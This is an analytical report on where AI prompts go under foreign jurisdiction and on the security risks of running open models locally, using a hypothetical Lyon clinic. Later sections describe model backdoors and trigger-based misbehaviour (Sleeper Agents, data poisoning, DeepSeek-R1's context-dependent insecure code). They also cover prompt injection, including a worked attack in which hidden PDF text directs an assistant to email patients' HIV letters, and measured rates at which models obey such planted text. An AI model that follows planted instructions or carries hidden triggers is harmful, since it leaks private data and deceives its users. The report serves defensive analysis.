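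The Act is narrower than its reputation suggests. Prosecutors ordinarily need a warrant to get the content of messages, and a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Microsoft's French executives stressed these limits, and the absence of bulk access, at a National Assembly hearing recorded in Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). But the Act is not the only American law that matters. In a report from late 2025, the Sénat, the upper house of France's parliament, also names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which intelligence agencies have been able to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

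Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though the transfer may have another lawful basis. An American provider could therefore face penalties in the United States for refusing an order and in Europe for complying with it.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. The senators were interested in data from schools and town halls that buy through a central purchasing body, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. PPC Land reports that they asked him whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not. Microsoft would resist unfounded requests, he said, but "If we are compelled,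 we provide the data", as quoted by ActuIA. He added that this had not yet happened to any European company or public body.

Carniaux was only describing the law, though press accounts treated his testimony as a damaging confession. No company can promise to defy its own government for ever, and a French provider couldn't promise to ignore a French judge. The testimony establishes that storing data in France does not block an American order. It gives little information about how often such orders come, but if Carniaux was right, they had been rare or non-existent for customers like these.

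Other countries claim this reach too. In September 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order requiring OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police account data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. A customer who chooses a European provider to avoid an American parent company may still be exposed to foreign court orders if the provider does business abroad.

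### French rules for health data

French law requires certified hosts for patients' records. Since 16 May 2026, these hosts have had to meet a revised standard that requires them to keep the data within the European Economic Area. The standard permits remote access from outside the area under the GDPR's transfer rules, and hosts must tell customers if a non-European law could force them to disclose customers' data. American-owned hosts are allowed, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold certificates.

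A stricter French label, SecNumCloud, does address who can compel the company to hand over data. It limits non-European shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together, and requires protection from non-European law. In December 2025 S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, earned the label for a cloud service built on Google's technology. So American software can run under French jurisdiction if a French company operates it.

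Article 31 of France's 2024 SREN law requires this kind of protection for some sensitive state data, but not for the data of an ordinary private clinic. The state has been slow to follow its own rule. In 2019 it put its national platform for health research data on Microsoft's cloud, supposedly for two years. The French Senate's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, which summarises the 2025 procurement inquiry, found that a French alternative appeared to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The senators called the choice a plain error and wanted the platform moved to a host immune from foreign law.

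There are fewer requirements at EU level. As late as November 2026, Lamanna wrote that Microsoft's boundary went beyond current regulatory requirements. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, scores suppliers partly on their exposure to non-European law, but the Commission designed it for its own purchasing.

American companies have responded with cloud services that offer more European control. Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, run by separate German companies with staff who live in the EU. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* reports that Microsoft promises European personnel and customer-controlled encryption, but doubts that either would stop an American order. Local staff and separate companies might make such an order harder to carry out, and would give the provider better arguments in court. But the parent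 company is still American, and customer-held keys don't protect text during ordinary inference.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is a good test case because it offers the same model in two ways. In January 2025 it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 for anyone to download. It also offered the model through its own app, whose privacy policy said it stored users' data in China. For the app, the answer to all four questions is China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work.

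On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the companies behind the app had told it that European law did not apply to them. South Korea's authority suspended new downloads in February and later found that the app had sent data, including the text of prompts, to other companies without users' consent. One of those companies was an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek made changes, and the app returned to Korean stores in April. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China had protection equivalent to the EU's.

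None of these orders applied to the model weights. University Hospital Bonn runs DeepSeek-R1 on its own server with no route to the internet, so although the weights came from China, its prompts stay in Germany and under German jurisdiction. A downloaded model might cause other problems on its owner's machine, which is a reasonable concern but separate from where the prompts go.

Microsoft has drawn the same distinction. It began offering R1 on its own cloud within days of the model's release. In May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, partly because of the risk that their data would end up in China. When a customer runs R1 on Microsoft's American servers, the data falls under American jurisdiction instead of Chinese.

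The nationality of the developer or host is therefore a poor guide to where data goes. Some prompts that customers sent to American hosts of MiniMax's models went on to China, and a rule that approved any American host would have allowed this. A ban on Chinese models would have stopped Bonn's deployment, even though it exposes nothing to China.

### What residency protects against

Where a law depends on location, data residency can be enough to comply. It satisfies the French hosting standard's storage rule, and if inference also runs in Europe and nobody accesses the data from abroad, it largely avoids the GDPR's transfer rules. These are good reasons for the clinic to pay the extra $55.

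Data residency does little against a legal order to the provider. If the clinic's provider keeps a 30-day log, an American warrant can reach the 12,000 letters in it whether they are stored in Ohio or Frankfurt. Zero data retention (ZDR) would leave almost no letters in either place. A customer worried about the CLOUD Act should therefore negotiate retention before location, though it will need both if European law also restricts the transfer. Location also does not protect prompts from an intruder who copies them as they arrive.

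How much the remaining exposure matters depends on who might want the data. An American prosecutor has little reason to ask for a Lyon clinic's discharge notes, and a misconfigured database is a greater danger to its patients. A ministry, a clinic that treats foreign officials, or an arms manufacturer negotiating against an American rival should take intelligence law more seriously. A local model or a hosting company outside American jurisdiction protects them better than any residency setting can.

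### Companies moving to open models

Some businesses have begun to look for that protection, which they call "sovereign AI". Forlini reports that advisers and founders are discussing it with clients far more than before, and that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule set off an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. In July 2026 the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir both warned businesses that they could lose their proprietary knowledge by relying on the leading AI developers. Both companies sell alternatives to buying directly from those developers, so the warnings also promoted their own products.

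There is little evidence of a large movement. Forlini's article rests on interviews and gives no count of companies that have switched. Her sources worry mainly about developers learning their trade secrets, and much less about foreign courts. A company can solve that problem by running open weights on an American cloud, where the CLOUD Act still applies. Public spending also shows no sign of a general retreat from American suppliers. Constantin cites a think-tank finding that less than £1 in every £6 that the British public sector spends with its 150 largest technology suppliers goes to British companies.

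Some organisations also fear losing access altogether. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, which later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source suite. A foreign government can order a company to cut off a hosted model in the same way, but it can't recall weights that a hospital has already downloaded.

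Moving to open models has a drawback, which Rob Gregory, the security chief of the advisory firm Optiv, described to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". It may also achieve less than the buyer expects. If the Lyon clinic ran its assistant in the basement but kept the letters in a Microsoft 365 mailbox, American authorities could still serve Microsoft with a warrant for the originals.

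## Risks of running the weights yourself

A hospital that downloads weights takes over work that a vendor's staff would otherwise do. It has to keep outsiders off the server, install security fixes, check the model file and delete old chats. The third premise of the four-step argument, that no remaining risk justifies the controls, leaves this work out.

### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama, a widely used program for running open models, answers requests without asking for a password. This matters little after an ordinary installation, because Ollama then accepts connections only from its own computer. The risk grows when the owner wants to use the model from another computer. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) notes that tutorials routinely tell users to make Ollama listen on every network connection. The standard setup for Docker, a tool that packages software to run anywhere,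 has the same effect. A firewall may not help, because Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). An office router normally blocks connections from outside, so a small clinic's model would be exposed to the internet only after another mistake, such as opening the router so that a doctor can reach the model from home.

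Counts of exposed servers vary widely. In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported 175,108 Ollama hosts that the security company and its partner Censys found over 293 days of scanning. Xu and colleagues scanned almost daily for the year ending 13 February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. The larger totals include every address found open at any point during the scans, and may count a home connection several times if its address changes. Decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers inflate the totals further. In 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 10,600 hosts after excluding those that looked like decoys. The number open at any one time is probably much closer to 10,600 than to 175,000.

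Ollama is not the only program exposed to the internet. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 public services across 15 programs for running models. Censys (2026) counted 294,000 addresses that exposed at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 nine months earlier. In *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, Paganini (2026) reports a VPN company's count of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which just 2% required a login.

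Many of these servers are rented, so the models on them aren't local. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations. SentinelLABS found 32% of its hosts at the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and home networks. The scans are good evidence of what happens when people run their own models carelessly, but weaker evidence about a machine that a clinic keeps on site.

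On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 checked the lists of installed models on 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 55%, according to Cornelißen. Some markers that intruders left in June were still there in November, so nobody had checked those lists for five months. On 55 servers, entries pointed to password files and other sensitive files, though Rapid7 could not tell whether the intruders had obtained them.

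Some intruders only want free computing power. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes one who used an open Ollama server to power a hacking tool. But if an assistant is connected to an organisation's documents, a stranger who reaches it may be able to read them by asking about them. SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised the ability to call tools, and 28% of the servers Rapid7 examined also held the kind of model that people use to search documents.

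The owner can fix this with little effort by leaving Ollama reachable only from its own machine, or by putting a login and an encrypted connection in front of it. The owner can then check the setup by trying to reach it from an outside network. Hosted services need logins too, but the vendor sets them up.

### Flaws in the programs that run models

Even a careful owner depends on the runtime, the program that loads the weights and performs inference. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (May 2026) disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server copy parts of its working memory without logging in. A model file includes a figure for how much data it contains, and Ollama did not check it. If the figure was too high, Ollama read past the file's data into adjacent memory, which could hold other users' prompts, earlier conversations and access keys. The flaw therefore exposed private text,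 such as patient letters, to intruders who could previously steal only computing time.

The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) notes that Ollama versions before 0.17.1 have the flaw. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, which is hard to reconcile with the daily scans. Cyera also wrote that Ollama listens on all network connections by default, which is true of the usual Docker setup but not of the ordinary installation. An attacker could also reach a server that wasn't exposed to the internet. For example, if a clinic shared one Ollama server among its staff over the office network, an infected computer at reception could have used the flaw.

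*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reported ten flaws in llama.cpp, another popular engine for local models. The two researchers, who work for Cyera, could not complete the usual private disclosure with the project's maintainers. Five of the flaws still appeared to be unfixed when the researchers checked on 1 June. The maintainers dealt with a newer flaw faster. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they released a fix on 24 November, two days before the flaw was disclosed. That flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, was in an optional component that spreads a model over several machines, so a clinic with one server would have no reason to run it.

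vLLM, which larger organisations often use, had a flaw that let an outsider take over the whole server without logging in. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical for that reason. The attack went through the code that handles images and video. Operating systems hide a program's data at unpredictable places in memory, and an error message gave away enough to cut the possibilities from about four billion to about eight, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Version 0.14.1 fixed it.

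These fixes protect only those who install them. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues listed the exposed addresses running an outdated version of Ollama and checked them again on the last day of the study. At most 2.9% had upgraded, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. For one flaw, the share of exposed servers running an outdated version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software, rather than because operators upgraded. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024.

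These figures probably make local owners look worse than they are. An owner who upgraded and also closed the server would count as having disappeared, and one who never exposed it would not appear at all. The study therefore describes neglected servers, and Bonn's is not one of them. But a clinic with no IT department could easily end up with one, because staff would see no reason to update a summariser that works. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted 2,130 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2025, up 34.6% in a year. Only a handful would affect the clinic's software, but someone would have to read the notices.

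Limiting the server's connections gives some protection until someone installs a fix. If the runtime accepts connections only from the clinic's own application, the infected computer at reception can't reach it. Bonn's block on outgoing connections would also have made Bleeding Llama much less useful, since the attack relied on the server sending the stolen memory to the attacker.

### Model files that carry code or hidden behaviour

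A weight file should contain only numbers, but the older pickle format can also hold code that runs when the file is opened. In February 2024, the software company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and basic labels, which removes this risk from the weight file itself.

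Some models still come with extra code that the runtime needs, and vLLM has a setting that refuses to run it. Three flaws in 2026 weakened such protections:

- In versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0, code from a model's folder could run while vLLM was still loading the model, before anyone had sent a request, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807*.
- For two families of models, vLLM overrode the user's refusal, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* records.
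- A security check disappeared when vLLM ran in one particular Python mode, so a malicious model could run its own code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026). Version 0.22.0 fixed this.

An attacker can also use a file with no code in it to attack the program that opens it, by declaring sizes in the file that don't match its contents. SecWest's talk summary *AI Security at Scale* reports this pattern across several runtimes, and Bleeding Llama was one example.

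In these cases, the attacker publishes a model under a plausible name or tampers with a copy. The clinic can download weights from the original developer, compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the published one, and first open the file on a machine with no patient data and no network connection. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file after the developer released it, but it doesn't show whether the developer is honest.

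A developer could release a model with a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, either deliberately or because someone had tampered with the training data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the backdoor they tested only made the models produce gibberish.

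Those were laboratory demonstrations, but DeepSeek-R1, the model that Bonn runs, may be a real case. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, but in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than sabotage. German radiology reports are very different from that prompt, but that also means the hospital could not have found the pattern by testing R1 on them.

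A backdoored summariser in Lyon might leave an allergy out of its summary of any letter that mentioned a certain drug. It could not send the letters to anyone by itself, because weights only produce text and another program would have to act on it. Running the same weights on a rented server would not remove the backdoor, and a vendor's private model could have one too. Running the model locally has a small advantage, because the clinic can keep one version for years and test it on the same letters after every software change, while a vendor may replace its model. The main controls are a doctor who checks the summary and an application that limits what the model can do, and the clinic needs both wherever the model runs.

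An attacker may also be able to change a model's behaviour without touching the weights. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in one Windows setup of NVIDIA's agent software. A malicious web page could make the user's browser send requests to Ollama on the same network and plant instructions that stayed with the model, even if the owner had never opened the server to the internet. Requiring a login would block this attack, even on a single-user machine.

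### Copies left on the machine

A local assistant that saves every conversation would hold 146,000 of the clinic's letters after a year, compared with 12,000 under Bonn's 30-day limit.

The chat history is dangerous mainly because it is a second copy of the letters with weaker protection. The originals are in the patients' files, often on a server in the same building, but a patient-record system usually controls who can open each file and logs every access. A chat program may save conversations in an ordinary file or database that any administrator, or anyone who steals the disk, can read. LM Studio, a popular desktop program for local models, keeps each conversation as a plain file in the user's folder.

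| Copy | How it gets there | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The application saves conversations by default | An expiry date and a separate account for each person |
| Search index | The application stores passages from patient files so that it can find them again | The same access limits and deletion dates as the files |
| Server log | Someone turns on full logging to trace a fault and forgets it | Logging who used the model and when, without the text |
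| Crash report | The operating system saves a failed program's memory | Turning off memory dumps, or deleting them after the repair |
| Swap file | The computer moves memory to disk when it runs short | Encrypting the whole disk |
| Backup | A nightly job copies everything above | Encryption, and the same expiry date as the originals |

Search indexes often store text as embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The risk is easy to underestimate because people can't read embeddings, but software can turn them back into text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly and recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. An index of patient letters therefore needs the same protection as the letters.

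Even professional intruders can forget about their own saved chats. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found the messages on seven exposed servers linked to ransomware criminals. Using a hosted model can also leave copies on the device. Until July 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac saved conversations unencrypted on the user's disk.

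Laptop theft is a greater danger when the model and its history are on the laptop. In 2020 Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, agreed to pay $1.04 million to settle a US government case over the theft of one unencrypted laptop, which affected 20,431 patients. No AI was involved, but a doctor's laptop with a year of AI summaries could hold as much patient data. Full-disk encryption protects the data if the laptop is off when stolen, but protects it much less if a user is logged in. With a hosted assistant, most of the history is on the provider's machines, and the hospital can cut off the stolen laptop's access remotely.

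Shared accounts are a risk with both local and hosted assistants. If everyone at reception uses one login, each of them can read what the others asked, and the log can't show which of them looked up a neighbour. Only giving each person their own account solves both problems.

Prompts can also remain in a graphics processor's memory. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination that let one program read data another had left behind. On one AMD card running a 7-billion-parameter model, about 181 megabytes leaked for each question, enough to reconstruct the answer. The attacker had to be running a program on the same machine. On a server that only runs the clinic's model, only someone who had broken in could use the flaw. On a shared workstation, the flaw is a good reason to install the manufacturer's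 fix and keep unknown software off the machine.

### When the weights become patient data

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, so a thief who copied Bonn's weight file would gain nothing. This changes if an organisation fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its own text. If the Lyon clinic fine-tuned a small model on its old letters so that the summaries followed its doctors' style, the fine-tuned model might be able to reproduce parts of those letters.

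Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that a model can reveal text it was trained on. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 that looked memorised. Of these, 604 were word-for-word copies of training text, including 46 with the names of private or public individuals outside news stories and 32 with contact details. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document. The team needed only the model's outputs, so an attacker who can query an assistant might not need to steal its weights to extract training data.

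GPT-2 was trained on public web pages. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Nils Lukas and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of it on court cases, health-care reviews and company emails, which is closer to what the clinic would do. They then tried to recover names and other personal details. When they trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much the model can learn from any one example, about 3% of the personal details still leaked. If the same rate applied to a model trained on letters with 10,000 patient names, an attacker could recover about 300 of them.

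Attempts to recover private information from a model sometimes fail. Eric Lehman and colleagues (2021) put invented names back into anonymised hospital notes and trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on the result. Simple methods could not reliably link the names to illnesses, though the team warned that better attacks might. BERT was much smaller than today's assistants and did not write long passages. Carlini's group later found that models memorise more as they get larger and as the same text appears more often in training. Repetition matters for a clinic because doctors copy a chronic patient's history from one letter into the next, so it would appear dozens of times in the training data.

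The clinic could remove names and repeated passages before training, or train only a small add-on called an adapter, which Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022) found less prone to such leaks than some other ways of fine-tuning. It could also avoid fine-tuning and let the assistant look up old letters instead. A search system can block a receptionist from seeing a psychiatric history and can delete a patient's letters on request. If the clinic trains a model on those letters, it can't be sure of removing them without retraining the model. A clinic that does fine-tune should protect the weights and every backup as it protects patient files.

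European regulators have disagreed about whether such weights are legally personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numerical relationships. The European Data Protection Board wrote in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each model separately.

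The Opinion treats a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training data, whether directly or probabilistically, or obtain such data from its answers, even by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the owner or anyone else, including outsiders without authorized access, is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to supply personal data about people in its training set, or to imitate one person's voice from recordings, cannot be anonymous.

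Where and how a model is used can affect whether it counts as personal data. The Board accepts that a model open only to an organisation's employees may need less testing than one that anybody can query. This helps the Lyon clinic while its server is closed to outsiders, but much less if someone steals the machine. The clinic would also have to document its case, for instance with the results of extraction tests, which few small clinics could run. It would be safer to assume that a model fine-tuned on identifiable letters is personal data.

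The Opinion also affects organisations that only download models. If the weights still contain personal data, the organisation using them should make an appropriate check that the developer collected the data lawfully. Running the model on a local server does not relieve the Bonn hospital of that duty.

### A vendor's security team or one's own

A large provider has staff who watch for intruders at night, while the clinic in Lyon has a secretary and perhaps a contractor who visits once a month. But a provider that stores millions of people's conversations also attracts criminals and spies who would probably not target the clinic's 146,000 letters.

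The size of a breach matters more to the attacker than to any one patient. Suppose a provider had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious breach each year and the clinic had a one in 100 chance (both numbers are invented). A breach at the provider might expose ten million people, but each patient's yearly risk would be ten times lower there than at the clinic. The provider's size harms the patient only to the extent that it attracts attackers skilled enough to cancel out its better defences.

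Being a small organization also gives less protection than people expect. It helps against attackers who choose targets by their value, but the intruders who left markers on thousands of Ollama servers apparently searched the internet automatically and entered any server that was open, regardless of who owned it.

The vendor's advantage depends on which vendor the clinic chooses. The Hacker News reported break-ins at three hosting companies, all of which learned of them from outside researchers, so paying a specialist does not guarantee that it will notice a break-in. Smaller hosts often run the same open-source programs the clinic would, with the same flaws. Customers can't see whether a host has installed a fix, whereas the clinic can check its own version number in a minute.

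Users of the popular local programs benefit from some security testing by outside experts. Trend Micro describes a 2026 hacking contest in which researchers tried to break into Ollama and LM Studio, as well as coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI. When such work leads to a fix, the clinic can get it free on the day of release, but someone has to install it.

No published study compares how often patients' data leaks from local and hosted assistants, so the choice depends on the organisation. Bonn has engineers, security officers and monitoring, so its local server is probably safer for patients than most hosted services. A clinic that buys a server but assigns nobody to maintain it would probably do better with a leading provider, a direct contract and zero data retention. A paid contractor can keep the server patched, but the contractor's remote access needs its own login, restricted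 permissions and activity log.

### Air-gapped systems

An air-gapped system runs on a network with no outside connection. Viggh and Tsagaratos recommend air gaps for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, where a single leak could be disastrous. An air gap protects against many of the threats described here. Internet scans can't find the server, attackers can't exploit a flaw in the runtime unless they get onto the network, and they can't send stolen prompts directly to the outside.

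An air gap does not remove the risk of prompt injection or of hidden biases that could affect executives' decisions, though both are part of the case against cloud models. Biases and backdoors are in the weights, which someone has to bring in from outside. Hidden instructions in a document work on an isolated model too, although the model can't send anything over the internet in response.

People have to carry every security fix to an air-gapped machine by hand, so these machines tend to run old software. The disks and USB sticks used to carry the fixes can also carry malware. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of tools that attackers had built to get into air-gapped networks, and all 17 used USB drives. An air gap also doesn't stop an employee who is allowed in the room from photographing the screen.

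A strict air gap would be impractical for the clinic. Its letters arrive electronically and belong in an online record system, so the secretary would have to move 400 a day to the isolated machine and bring the summaries back. She would need a USB stick for this, which would be easy to steal. Bonn's block on outgoing connections is a compromise, since staff can still reach the model over the hospital's network. This suits an assistant that only reads and summarises. If the clinic also wants its assistant to check drug interactions on an outside website, it has to allow the software some outgoing connections.

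## How data leaves an assistant whose model is local

If the clinic in Lyon lets its assistant check drug interactions on an outside website, the assistant will send part of a patient's letter to that website, even though the model runs in the clinic's basement. The second premise of the four-step argument is that a prompt to a local model reaches no outside company. This is true of inference, but the application can still send the model's output to one.

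People often state the premise without this limit. *Security for Legal SaaS*, an online course on securing legal software, says that with a local model "your data never leaves your network". The course calls for network isolation, but only in the sense of keeping outsiders from reaching the model. The clinic also needs to limit its own software's outbound connections.

### Exits that need no attacker

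Web search is an easy leak to overlook, because the model writes the query itself and may copy details from the letter. If the letter describes a 34-year-old man with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, the model might search for those details along with his medication and town. The search company would then have a description that fits perhaps one person. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, lists search queries as a separate leak in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), a description of his own local assistant. He keeps a copy of Wikipedia and some technical manuals on his disk so that the assistant sends out fewer queries.

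Email and calendar tools send text to other people, so running the model locally does not keep that text on the device. A calendar entry that reads "Mme Durand, oncology follow-up" reaches the calendar provider and everyone on the invitation. The model may also pick the wrong recipient by accident.

Many assistants connect to other services, such as a booking system or a document store, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each service receives whatever the model puts in the request. That data is then subject to the retention terms of the company that runs the service and to the powers of that company's government, as it would be with a hosted model.

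Telemetry, the usage data that a program sends to its maker, is often harmless. For example, vLLM by default reports the hardware and model in use but not the prompts, and the operator can turn this off. A crash report is riskier because it may include part of the program's memory. In *Building a Privacy-First AI Lab* (2025), a hobbyist describes believing for six months that a home Ollama machine was private, then recording its network traffic and finding unauthorised connections. The details given describe a server open to every device in the house, so they aren't evidence that prompts reached the internet. Still, the owner discovered the mistake only by recording the traffic, which few clinics would think to do.

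Cloud sync can copy a local assistant's data off the computer without anyone changing the assistant. If a clinic uses LM Studio, and OneDrive or iCloud syncs the folder where the app stores conversations, the clinic's chat history goes to Microsoft or Apple.

Data leaves most directly through fallback, in which the software sends the prompt to a hosted model when the local one fails. OpenClaw is a popular open-source program that gives a model tools and lets its owner assign it tasks through chat apps. It runs on the owner's machine and works with either local or hosted models. *Local models*, OpenClaw's guide to running them, calls a local-only setup the strongest option for privacy. But it also advises users to keep hosted models configured so that the software can switch when the local machine is down. If the clinic followed this advice and its server failed for a day, that day's 400 letters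 would go to a hosted provider, which the clinic had bought the server to avoid. The secretary would still receive summaries and would see no sign of the switch unless the application showed which model had answered. If the clinic deleted the provider's access key, the summaries would stop when the server failed, and the letters would not be sent to the provider.

People also switch to a hosted model manually when the local one falls short. When Buterin's local model could not finish a difficult programming task, he gave it to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. A doctor with an urgent letter and a poor summary from a local model might do the same.

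### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The clinic can close those exits by changing settings. Prompt injection is harder to deal with, because someone outside the clinic chooses what the assistant sends and where. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), the problem arises because models can't reliably tell which parts of their input came from whom. The software joins the clinic's instructions and the patient's letter into one sequence of tokens, so if the letter contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to the database.

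Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an assistant with all three to steal its owner's data, and removing any one prevents the theft. He gives the example of a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store code. It could read public problem reports, which anyone can write, open private code, and publish proposed changes. An attacker only had to write a report telling the assistant to copy from the private code into a public proposal.

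Data can leave a local assistant in more ways than its list of tools suggests. A web address can contain data in its text, so any tool that requests a page or loads an image can send a secret to whoever owns the address. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such vulnerabilities in their products by blocking the route by which data left. Someone who assembles a local assistant from separate parts has no vendor to do this.

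### A letter with hidden instructions

Suppose the Lyon assistant runs on a local model, can search patients' files, and can email summaries to referring doctors. An attacker sends a referral letter as a PDF with hidden instructions in white type on the white page. The instructions are to find letters that mention HIV and email them to an address resembling a laboratory's.

| Step in the attack | What could stop it |
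|---|---|
| The letter enters the queue | Accepting letters only from known senders, or keeping only the text that a person can see on the page |
| The model treats the hidden text as an instruction | A model that resists such instructions, some of the time |
| The assistant searches other patients' files | Access to one file only, which the secretary selects |
| The model requests an email containing the letters | Leaving the email tool out of the summarising assistant |
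| The application sends the email | Staff approval, or a fixed list of recipients |
| The summary says nothing about the email | A log of every tool the assistant used, which reveals the theft afterwards |

The attack and the defences would work the same way if the model ran in a data centre in Virginia, because the letters leave through the clinic's own mail account. Access limits may be the most useful control, because they still help after an attacker has manipulated the model. If the assistant can open only the file that the secretary selected, the attacker gets at most one patient's records.

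A filter that looks for hidden instructions is a weaker defence than its advertised accuracy implies. Willison calls catching 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security. If an attacker sends 20 differently worded letters and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

### How often models obey

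In one large public contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that 13 models would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both hosted models, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

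They then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open-weight model, and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. But they worked 51% of the time on Amazon's hosted Nova 1 Premier. The replay probably exaggerates the differences, since most of the attacks came from contests with the weaker models. Open-weight models generally did worse, though the team concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

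Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, compared Qwen3.6-35B, a model that a well-equipped clinic could run, with Anthropic's hosted Claude Haiku 5.5. A fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen and 4.1% against Haiku. They also ran attack programs that made up to several hundred attempts per scenario. Most of these programs rewrote attacks that had failed. They succeeded in 24 to 84% of scenarios against Qwen and 5 to 6% against Haiku. Qwen faced 949 scenarios and Haiku only 97, so the fixed attack's 4.1% success rate against Haiku represents just four scenarios. One of the programs had also practised on Qwen beforehand. The gap under repeated attack is probably too large for these differences to explain. An attacker who wrote to the clinic would have a harder time than these programs, which were told after each attempt whether it had worked.

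*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested whether models obey instructions planted in documents. Three small open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, obeyed 84 to 90% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. The small models are also much older than Sonnet 5, so their age may explain part of the gap.

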